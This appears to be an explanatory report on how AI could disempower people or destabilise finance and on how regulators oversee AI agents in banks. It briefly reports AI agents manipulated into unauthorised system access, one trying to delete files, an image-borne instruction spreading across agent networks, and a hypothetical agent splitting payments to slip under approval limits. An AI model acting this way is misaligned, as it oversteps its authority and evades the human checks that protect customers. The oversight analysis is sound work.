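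In support of the first premise, Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP and that about 60% of GDP goes to labour. A company that ignores what people want loses customers and staff. States also need people, as taxpayers and soldiers, and the paper cites states funded by oil revenue as examples of governments that can ignore their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it earns a great deal from oil and remains a strong democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive, at least for some decades, after a state stops depending on its citizens.

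Capital allocation is important to the argument because it decides which companies grow and what they build. A pension saver's money now passes through trustees and fund managers, who are slow but can ask whether an investment makes sense. If AI managers earned higher returns, funds that insisted on human approval would lose clients to funds that didn't. The companies receiving the money might also have AI managers, and so might their suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that markets could become too fast and complex for people to take part in.

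The savers would still be the legal owners. They would be entitled to the income from their assets, could sell them or change manager, and as shareholders could appoint and dismiss directors. Courts could enforce these rights. Index funds already separate ownership from control to some extent, because savers provide the money while a few large fund companies cast the votes, and this hasn't ruined the savers. But ownership would not help people understand what an AI manager was doing or give them any say over capital that belongs to others. It would do little for people with few assets, and it would protect owners only while a state was willing to enforce their rights.

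People could also become richer while losing influence, for example, if they direct spending of 100 a year that grows by 2% annually, while AI systems direct 10 a year that grows by 20%.

| | Now | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that people direct | 100 | 149 |
| Spending that AI systems direct | 10 | 383 |
| People's share of the total | 91% | 28% |

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people have more than before but decide less. It becomes absolute disempowerment if they can no longer afford scarce necessities. If the price of land rose in line with total spending, it would reach 4.8 times its original level, and people's 149 would buy about 31% as much land as their 100 did. Energy and raw material prices could rise in the same way.

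The example assumes that the owners of the AI-run companies never withdraw their profits and spend them. If they did, people would be directing much of the 383. The argument therefore depends on owners either losing the power to redirect the money or losing out to competitors if they try. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. This is good evidence for relative disempowerment but little evidence for destitution, since many of those aristocrats remained comfortable for generations.

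*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. Much of the remedy it proposes is ordinary social policy, such as making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues think this may only move the problem, because citizens who live on payments from a government funded by AI companies are under its power and have lost their economic leverage over it.

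### Can people still change course?

The recoveries after 1929 and 2008 are less reassuring here than they are about crashes, because this argument doesn't require a crash. Growth could be high and markets calm while people's influence shrinks, so there may be no obvious emergency to respond to. A government could close the markets, but that would do severe harm if AI-run companies supplied the country's food and power. Danielsson and Uthemann raised the same difficulty about switching off an AI that performs vital financial functions.

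Identity checks do not help much either, because an AI system can allocate money it doesn't own. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI ownership of assets and AI participation in markets, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that impose strict limits may fall behind others.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the second premise, or at least its timing. They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. For example, hospitals were slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found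 that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

Evidence from British finance partly supports both sides. Most firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey used AI, but few expected to let agents trade or make payments. Firms have adopted AI quickly but have been slow to give it authority. Authority matters more than use for gradual disempowerment, so the present evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor, although a few bold hedge funds could give AI more authority sooner than a survey of ordinary firms would suggest.

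In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most direct criticism. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that would slow the process. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks people would organise, resist and change the technology's path, as they often have before.

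Jedlička overstates this slightly. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The tobacco industry did this for decades. But the tobacco example also supports Jedlička's argument, because governments eventually restricted tobacco heavily despite the industry's money. Neither side has measured whether corporate influence or government restriction would be stronger.

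Jedlička instead expects conflict over AI to cause abrupt changes of its own, possibly before very advanced systems exist. He calls such a break a "social singularity". He gives bank runs as one example of how a belief can make itself true. Depositors who feared that AI was about to damage the economy could cause a real crisis even if they were wrong.

### Crises that wear institutions down

In the third argument, finance helps weaken a society, which then collapses from another cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes between decisive risk, where an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, and accumulative risk, where a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

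In her illustration, set in 2040, a market collapse is an intermediate step toward catastrophe. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, trading systems have made markets unstable, and fabricated media have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, riots follow, governments cannot agree on a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

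The argument has four premises:

1. AI causes repeated disruptions in the economy, politics and security. (Some evidence, so far of limited disruptions.)
2. These disruptions make one another worse. (Evidence for particular links.)
3. Institutions do not recover fully before the next disruption arrives. (Disputed.)
4. Eventually a shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. (Conjecture.)

On the first two premises, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) is the fullest account of how AI agents could interact badly. Hammond and colleagues argue that a system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm as part of a network. Their market example is the Flash Crash of 2010. They add that a small change, such as adding a few agents, can sometimes abruptly change how a whole network behaves.

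One experiment simulated up to a million AI agents that exchanged images. A single malicious image could spread instructions through the entire network, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, for instance, the instructions would reach 2,000 agents in 11 steps and a million in 20. Defenders of a network 500 times as large would therefore have only nine more steps in which to respond.

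Competition could also make agents less cooperative without anyone intending it, because firms tend to replace agents that earn less than their rivals. In another experiment, successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next in a game that rewarded cooperation. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% among Claude agents, but among GPT-4 agents it started near 70% and declined. These are old models, but the difference suggests that the outcome depends on the agents as well as the market.

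Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on such instability uses small, abstract games, and that they know of no chaotic dynamics in today's frontier systems. They support the idea that interacting agents could cause more disruptions, but do not try to show that a market disruption would be irreversible. Their remedies include enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour becomes extreme, and limits on how many agents interact. All of these need an authority that still functions, and there might not be one if Kasirzadeh's third premise were true.

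There is evidence that financial crises can weaken defences against other dangers. The Associated Press and KHN, a health news service, reported in 2020 that American state and local public health departments had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the 2008 recession, which left them with fewer staff to respond to Covid-19. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. A financial crisis would therefore be a more plausible contributor to disaster if it cut funding for pandemic prevention.

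### Do institutions recover between crises?

The third premise depends on how often crises come and how fast institutions recover. Suppose institutions start with a capacity of 100, each crisis removes 20, and they regain 2 a year. With a crisis every ten years, they recover completely each time and never fall below 80. With a crisis every five years, they regain only half of what they lose. Capacity falls to 70 in the second crisis and 60 in the third, and reaches zero in the ninth, 40 years after the first. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how crises that do no lasting harm when they are rare can ruin institutions when they come more often.

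A typical rich country has one systemic crisis every 43 years. At that rate, institutions in the example would need to regain only about half a point a year to recover before the next one. The damage would accumulate only if AI made serious crises far more frequent or recovery far slower, and there is no sign yet that it has done either.

Crises can also leave institutions stronger than before. The United States created federal deposit insurance in 1933, regulators made banks hold more capital after 2008, and exchanges adopted new trading limits after the Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor use the trading limits as an example of how societies regulate new technology once it becomes consequential. Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, and also Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out this sort of correction. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries, but her scenario assumes that the overall trend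 is downwards.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. Tighter connection does remove one protection, because other regions used to be able to carry on while one collapsed. But the pandemic is an awkward example, because the same connections helped countries share research and distribute vaccines, and most economies recovered within a few years.

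Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to Kasirzadeh. They share her interest in slow, cumulative harm, but say that her account relies too much on attackers and that their own concern is "the current path of capitalism". They think such risks are unlikely to be existential, though extremely serious. Their essay sets out a worldview and gives little separate argument for that judgement, but the history of financial crises supports it. Kasirzadeh allows a weaker reading of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic rather than existential, and this reading is much easier to defend for harm that passes through finance.

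### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that discussing extinction from AI does damage because it diverts time and money from people AI already harms. In finance, those people include borrowers rejected because of biased credit models and customers who lose their savings to AI-assisted fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophic misalignment.

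Reading about existential risk does not seem to distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The reading made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it can't show how a regulator with a fixed budget and a small technical staff would divide its time.

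Kasirzadeh thinks the two concerns belong together. If present harms can build up into an existential catastrophe, reducing them also reduces existential risk. This argument suits measures such as better cybersecurity, which protects savers from thieves and would also hinder an AI system trying to steal money. It is less suited to harms that are serious but don't accumulate. An unfair refusal of a loan matters because of what it does to the borrower, whether or not it makes civilisation more fragile.

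Some remedies do conflict. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build the most capable models might make it easier to prevent a loss of control, but it would leave banks dependent on fewer suppliers, so one fault could hit many banks at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that restricting who can have powerful AI creates single points of failure. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces their later essay on the downsides of such intervention. A financial authority worried about both dangers can start with measures that help against either, such as tested backups and the power to pause automated systems. For licensing, it would have to decide how much extra systemic risk to accept in return for an uncertain reduction in existential risk.

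## What do regulators require of financial firms that use AI?

Regulators mostly apply the same rules to AI as to any other technology. A bank that uses AI must still control its risks, treat customers properly and answer for its mistakes. Few binding rules mention AI by name, and most guidance on AI agents is voluntary. Regulators imposed these duties to protect customers and keep firms and the financial system stable, not to prevent human extinction.

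An example shows how requirements differ between countries. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay customers' bills and move their spare cash into savings accounts. The agent misreads an instruction and sends 20,000 pounds, dollars or euros of a customer's money to the wrong account.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its international guidance on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all 12 practices. Four concern the firm as a whole:

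- The board and senior managers make sure that AI fits the firm's strategy and appetite for risk.
- The firm settles who is responsible for AI.
- It adds AI to its ordinary risk management and records where it uses it.
- It updates its skills and controls as the technology changes.

The other eight cover an AI system from the first idea to retirement. The firm assesses how risky the use is, chooses suitable technology, and checks the data. It tries to understand how the system reaches its answers, tests it before and after launch, and has people supervise it. It also protects the system from cyberattacks and manages its dependence on outside suppliers.

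Much of this would be good advice for any software. Agents are the main reason for the additions, and firms were already using them for fraud detection and customer service when the draft came out in June, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). DIGIT describes a case from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. These results are a good reason to test agents, but they don't show how often agents misbehave in use.

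The FSB cannot make law, so the practices are not binding. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls them a "menu" from which firms can choose according to their size and the importance of the AI system. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that this leaves the choice to firms with a commercial reason to move fast, and warned that the document might validate whatever they were already doing.

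The draft's wording partly supports this objection, because it describes what financial institutions do rather than what they must do. In one of its cases, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business but postponed it after finding that it did not consistently beat the existing model. The decision was sensible, but the bank made it without any FSB guidance, and a less careful bank could ignore the example.

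### When must an agent ask a person?

The FSB leaves oversight of AI largely to each firm. CNA reports that under the final guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, and should supervise agents more closely in higher-risk uses.

The June draft was more concrete about customers' money. It suggested that a person approve any transaction above a certain value, which it did not specify, or that two separate authorisations be required. Firms could also record everything an agent does and keep agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment. For other work, the draft suggested approval for high-risk actions and for any step outside the assigned task.

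Choosing the amount that triggers a check is difficult. Suppose the agent in the example proposes 2,000 payments a day, and each check takes a clerk three minutes. If the amount is £10,000 and 100 payments exceed it, the checks take five hours a day, and a clerk would probably have caught the £20,000 mistake. If the bank lowers the amount to £1,000 and 800 payments exceed it, the checks take 40 hours a day and require at least five clerks. A bank that wants to save on staff therefore has a reason to set the amount high or hurry the checks.

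A trigger for single payments also misses small mistakes that add up. The agent could send 1,000 wrong payments of £900 each, or £900,000 in total, without anyone reviewing any of them. If its instructions reward it for finishing quickly, it might split a £20,000 payment into 25 payments of £800 because these go through faster. The bank would also need to limit the total the agent can move in an hour or a day.

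The draft describes six forms of human oversight. Applied to the payment agent, they would work roughly like this:

| Form of oversight | What happens at the bank |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A clerk approves every payment |
| Human-on-the-loop | The agent pays on its own, and a clerk steps in when it is unsure |
| AI-in-the-loop | Monitoring software alerts a clerk to unusual payments |
| Human-in-command | Managers decide how much the agent can do and set its limits |
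| Kill switch | Staff can stop the agent at once, or hand its work back to people in stages |
| Contestability | A customer can challenge a payment and have a person review it |

Only human-in-the-loop approval requires a person to sign off on every payment, and even that fails if the clerk approves everything without checking. The draft therefore suggests that firms investigate when staff always agree with an agent, or when they override it so often that it may be pursuing the wrong goal.

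### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The June draft advised firms that use more and more agents to adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed this advice from the final version. CNA reports that firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they receive in unexpected ways.

The FSB said it had strengthened its advice on agents because of responses to the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and their distinct risks. CNA mentions no separate reason for dropping "synthetic employees", but the new wording suggests that it was dropped because staff controls rely on human qualities that agents may lack. An employee told to move a customer's spare cash into savings knows, without a written rule, to leave enough for the rent, and knows she could lose her job if she doesn't. An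 agent may follow the same instruction exactly and leave the customer overdrawn.

An agent's abilities can also change much faster than an employee's. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that this can happen when agents "gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". A bank may also run thousands of copies of one agent, all of which could misread the same instruction at the same time.

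Some staff controls still make sense for AI agents, though it would be a mistake to assume that an agent has an employee's common sense. The draft recommended giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and requiring a second authorisation for large payments. Banks use similar controls against rogue traders, and these controls work regardless of what the trader is thinking.

Researchers who worry about existential risk are also concerned that an AI agent may interpret its goal in unexpected ways. The FSB focuses more narrowly on unauthorised actions, data breaches and disruption to the systems connected to an agent.

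### United States: model guidance without agents

In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Banks were to keep a list of their models and have each one tested by people who had not built it. The testers also needed enough authority to challenge the builders.

Three regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new version, announced in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), has banks match their controls to the risk of each model. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

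The revision excludes generative and agentic AI models because, the OCC explains, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out that other kinds of AI remain in scope. The guidance covers a decision-tree model that scores loan applications but not an agent that can empty a customer's account. If the payment agent uses an ordinary fraud model, the guidance presumably covers the fraud model but not the language model that decides whether to act on its warning.

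The guidance has little force even for the models it covers, so the exclusion makes less difference than it appears to. The FDIC said that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors will criticize a bank only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or a breach of the law. Those limits apply to agents too. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026) also tells banks to use their own risk management to decide on controls for tools the guidance does not cover.

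Banks still don't know which controls a supervisor would accept for an AI agent. An opinion article in American Banker argues that regulators have left bankers to work this out themselves. Regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, so more guidance may follow.

Meanwhile, they are asking banks directly. In October 2026, according to people who spoke to Reuters for the Khaleej Times story, the three regulators wanted to know:

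- what limits banks put on agents, and how they monitor and approve what the agents do;
- whether banks can trace and audit an agent's decisions;
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority;
- whether people still take part in key decisions;
- how the bank would shut an agent down.

The regulators also asked whether banks use Chinese-developed models. They asked both small and large banks these questions, but the sources said the regulators were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. Several of the questions address the same topics as the FSB's practices, so a bank that had followed the voluntary guidance would have many of the answers ready.

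If the payment agent sent $20,000 to the wrong account, US consumer law would help the customer. A bank generally has ten business days to investigate a reported error in an electronic transfer, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money, and it must correct any error it finds. The law is much less clear about what the bank should have done to prevent the error.

In September 2026 a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance and that the attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. State attorneys general enforce consumer law but generally can't write rules for national banks, so their warning creates no new duty for financial firms unless Congress acts.

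### The SEC rule that never took effect

Investment firms came closer to having a binding federal rule in July 2023, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, under Gary Gensler, proposed one on the use of predictive analytics by brokers and investment advisers. Suppose a broker's app detects that a certain notification makes customers trade more, which earns the broker money but costs most of the customers money. The broker would have had to remove this conflict of interest or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it.

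The proposal covered almost any technology that predicts or guides investment behaviour. Critics complained that this could include a spreadsheet, and they had a point, because the definition depended little on a system's complexity or autonomy. The Commission, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal and more than a dozen others in June 2025.

Brokers must still act in the best interest of ordinary customers when they recommend an investment, and advisers owe their clients a broader duty of loyalty. If a broker's AI agent moved a customer's cash into a fund because the fund paid the broker more, those duties could still apply. But the proposal would have required firms to check their software for such conflicts before customers lost money.

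### European Union: strict rules for loans, few for payments

The EU has the most detailed binding rules, but they apply to particular uses of AI. Its AI Act of 2024 classes systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. A bank that uses one must monitor it, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Before first using it, the bank must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. An applicant refused a loan can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

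These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The effects of the delay may last longer than 16 months, because the Act generally exempts systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a model before that date may therefore avoid the duties for as long as it uses the model without significant design changes.

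Meanwhile, EU data protection law already gives borrowers some protection by restricting fully automated decisions that have serious effects. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Moving money does not by itself make the payment agent high-risk under the Act. The Act also exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the credit-scoring category. If the agent deals with customers directly, they must be able to tell that it is AI. But if the bank also lets the agent decide who gets an overdraft, the agent is probably assessing creditworthiness, and the Act's many duties for high-risk systems would apply once they take effect.

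The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more relevant to the agent's ordinary work. It covers the computer systems of banks, insurers, investment firms and many others, whether or not they use AI. The firm's board is responsible for managing technology risk. The firm must test its systems, keep a register of its technology suppliers, and have a way to leave any supplier that supports an important function. (The EU also oversees the most critical suppliers directly.)

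One misdirected payment of €20,000 would be unlikely to count as a major incident under DORA, but an agent that misdirected thousands of payments might well cause one. The bank would then have to send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it. A bank that could not reconstruct what its agent had done would struggle to meet those deadlines. Under EU payments law, the bank would also generally have until the end of the next business day to refund payments that customers had not authorised.

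### The European Central Bank's October deadline

The European Central Bank (ECB) has also required the largest banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber threats. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to 110 banks on 7 July 2026 and gave them until the end of October to produce a "comprehensive action plan". The plans had to include better back-up and recovery, according to the Khaleej Times story. One of that story's sources said euro area banks also had to map where they and their suppliers use AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way.

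About two weeks before the deadline, the same source said that significant gaps remained at some firms. The ECB does not appear to have published an assessment of the plans since, so there is no public evidence of how many banks met the demand or how good their plans were. The letter is not legally binding, but the ECB can follow up with binding requirements, including extra capital, for a bank it considers badly prepared.

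For the bank in the example, this demand mostly means being able to stop the agent and keep making payments without it, which requires staff who still know how to make them by hand.

### United Kingdom: existing rules

British regulators have chosen to apply existing rules to AI in finance rather than write a separate set. Each senior manager at a bank is personally accountable for an area of its business, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Banks must also set a limit on how much disruption to an important service, such as payments, is tolerable, and be able to stay within it.

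In the example, a named manager would have to show that she took reasonable steps to control the payment agent. She could not blame the agent or its supplier. If the customer had not authorised the £20,000 payment, the bank would normally have to refund it by the end of the next business day.

The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk define a model more broadly than the American guidance does. Their definition includes models that produce text rather than numbers, so the principles can apply to language models. But they are expectations rather than binding rules, and they apply only to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

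Rules about outcomes don't go out of date when the technology changes, and a bank can't escape them by replacing a clerk with an AI agent. But a manager may learn what counts as "reasonable steps" only after something has gone wrong. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers need to know about the systems they are responsible for.

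In October, the authorities still intended to work with banks on cyber risks rather than introduce new requirements, according to the Khaleej Times story. They were encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, an expensive back-up that is entirely independent of a bank's main systems and can take over if attackers damage those systems.

### Hong Kong: a person keeps control at first

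Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, issued final guidance on banks' use of generative AI with customers in August 2024. Under the guidance, a bank's board and senior managers remain accountable for every decision the AI drives. While a customer-facing system is new, the bank should keep a person in control of the system's decisions. Banks should also tell customers when a service uses generative AI and, as far as practicable, let them opt out or ask a person to step in. A bank that can't offer an opt-out should at least let customers have a decision reviewed.

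Hong Kong's circular is supervisory guidance rather than legislation, but it is clearer than the American, EU or British rules about how to oversee a newly launched payment agent. A person would keep control over the agent's decisions, including the transfer of 20,000, at least at first. The circular does not specify when the early stage ends, so a bank could still move to lighter oversight before it has enough evidence. Hong Kong will probably have to settle this soon, because many more of its financial institutions plan to use agents than use them now.

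### Would stricter rules do more harm than good?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI. In July 2026 she said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). She also chairs the FSB committee responsible for the 12 practices. In a 2024 speech, she warned that too much caution could push AI activity out of regulated banks and into less supervised firms.

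Not using AI also carries risks. A bank that refuses it may be worse at catching fraud, and fraud continues while a regulator reviews a new model. If a better fraud model would save customers £1 million a month, a six-month review costs them £6 million. The FSB listed weaker defences against cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI. Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, who led the FSB's work on AI, said the work was meant to help firms adopt AI responsibly while the technology changes rapidly. Detailed rules could be out of date within a year.

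Others think firms are already moving too fast. Michael Woodbridge of the accounting firm Grant Thornton told Reuters that adoption is "often outpacing the ability to put the controls in place". His firm advises companies on such controls, so he has an interest in saying this. But the gaps at euro area banks support his claim, as does many British firms' limited understanding of the AI they use.

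Firms have nevertheless been careful with agents that could move money, and few British firms expect to let agents make payments. Bowman's supporters could fairly say that banks have been this careful without strict rules. But because of this caution, a binding rule on payment agents would disrupt very few banks now, and it would be much harder to introduce once thousands of customers depended on such agents.

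Bowman is arguing mainly about low-risk uses and the critics are worried mainly about agents, so they disagree less than they seem to. A tool that summarises documents does not need the same approval process as an agent that can send money abroad. By Bowman's principle, regulators should give the agent more attention, yet the American guidance excludes both because they use generative AI.

A few clear minimum rules for AI agents that move money, such as a daily cap on transfers and a tested way to stop the agents, would probably do little to slow useful adoption. They might even speed it up at cautious banks, which now have to guess what a supervisor will accept.

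## What are authorities doing about dangers no single firm can control?

Financial authorities are collecting data on AI, simulating markets of AI agents and starting to supervise the technology companies that many banks rely on. They have far less power over the companies that build frontier models. Nearly all of this work concerns systemic risk. Some measures officials now want from AI developers, such as tests before release, would also appeal to people worried about existential risk, but officials want them mainly to protect the financial system.

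### Ten good plans that fail together

Suppose ten banks run their fraud checks on the same AI supplier, and each has a contract to switch to the same backup supplier if the first one fails. A supervisor who examines the banks one at a time will pass all ten, because none has broken a rule. But the backup supplier has spare capacity for only three of them, so if the first supplier fails, seven banks will have no fraud checks.

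No bank could have found this problem alone, because none can see the other nine contracts. Under macroprudential policy, an authority reviews all ten plans together. It could tell some banks to choose a different fallback, or require the largest ones to keep a simple system of their own. Stricter rules for each bank would not help much unless someone also added up the contracts.

Plans for raising cash can clash in the same way. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England asked roughly 50 banks, insurers and funds how they would respond to a severe market shock, then told them how the others had reacted and asked again. Some funds had planned to survive the shock with loans that their banks did not intend to make.

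In *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) applied this reasoning to cyberattacks. She called stronger defences at each firm "essential, but not enough" and said authorities should treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely than before. She also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as in a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022, in which banks agreed to keep a joint network of branches open during blackouts. A similar arrangement for AI failures would work only if the rescuing bank did not depend on the failed supplier.

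Banks have even less control over a danger that begins at an AI laboratory. They can repair their own software, but they have no say in how the laboratory contains a model during testing or who can use it afterwards.

### What supervisors cannot yet see

Authorities need comparable data before they can add up firms' plans, and they have little of it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and relied heavily on surveys and conversations with firms. Countries defined AI differently, and officials often could not tell how critical an AI service was to the firm that used it. The FSB suggested indicators for authorities to track and encouraged them to agree on common definitions.

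Indirect suppliers are especially hard to count. Suppose 60 banks buy AI tools from 12 software companies, with five banks using each. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1. These 12 companies score 0.08, which looks safely diverse. But if nine of them build their tools on the same foundation model, 45 of the 60 banks depend on that model. If the other three companies each use a different model, the score by foundation model is 0.58. A survey covering only banks' direct suppliers would not reveal this shared dependence.

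Supervisors are trying to fill such gaps by asking banks directly. The Business Times' *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure* reported in February 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the European Central Bank (ECB) and other authorities were asking banks what they would do if a cloud provider or data centre suddenly became unavailable. One firm was mapping its links to the AI industry, including data centres' electricity suppliers, and a banker there called the work complex. If a bank struggles to map its own links, a supervisor will find it much harder to map those of a hundred banks.

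The data also age quickly. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms' use of AI every two years. Breeden said that in 2024 the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold between surveys. Banks have adopted the models much more slowly than the models have improved, but survey questions could still become well out of date before the next round.

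Cornelia Holthausen, who leads the ECB's work on macroprudential policy, also warned in November 2026 that rapid advances in AI pose several risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

### Simulated markets of AI agents

The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted the British authorities to run stress tests designed specifically for AI. Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank of England in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter that lawmakers published on 16 April (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). She agreed that such tests are valuable and rejected the Committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She said the Bank was studying a range of AI scenarios, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working on simulations of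 trading agents, but she did not commit it to a separate AI stress test.

The main simulation is a joint project with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and researchers compare them with managers that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The researchers control the conditions and observe how each kind of manager interprets information, divides its money between assets and responds to constraints over time. They want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. BIS says the project also covers effects under stress and possible ways to change the agents' behaviour.

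The rule-based managers provide a baseline, because some similarity between managers has nothing to do with AI. Suppose two rule-based managers make the same trade 60% of the time because their mandates leave them little choice. If two language-model managers do so 65% of the time, the language model adds little risk. At 95%, a supervisor would have good reason to worry. Even a clear result might not hold for real banks and funds, which may instruct their agents quite differently from those in the simulation.

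The partners launched the project in June 2026 and do not appear to have published results. Related work suggests that the type of AI will matter. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Investors that learned by trial and error, using Q-learning, all withdrew even when strong economic conditions gave them no reason to. Language-model investors never withdrew in strong conditions, but in middling conditions they struggled to coordinate and became hard to predict. A supervisor who knew only what share of funds use AI could not tell which of these problems to expect.

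Breeden hopes simulations can also test remedies. One idea is to include public policy in the agents' objectives. For example, suppose selling its bonds now would save a fund £5 million but lower their price, costing other investors £8 million. An agent that considers only its owner's money would sell. If the agent also subtracts a fraction w of other investors' losses, its score for selling is 5 − 8w, so it keeps the bonds once w is above 0.625.

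The fund would then lose £5 million to protect its competitors, so few funds would choose this setting unless everyone had to. The agent would also need to estimate losses at firms whose positions it cannot see. Limiting how fast any fund can sell would probably be easier, though it would also block some harmless sales.

Breeden also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Disconnecting only the AI agents would be risky, since they may be buying as well as selling. For example, if there are orders to buy 100 bonds and sell 120, and AI agents are behind 70 of the purchases and 72 of the sales, disconnecting them leaves 30 purchases and 48 sales. The share of sales without a buyer rises from about 17% to about 38%. A short halt for everybody avoids this problem, and exchanges already know how to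 run one.

### Critical third parties
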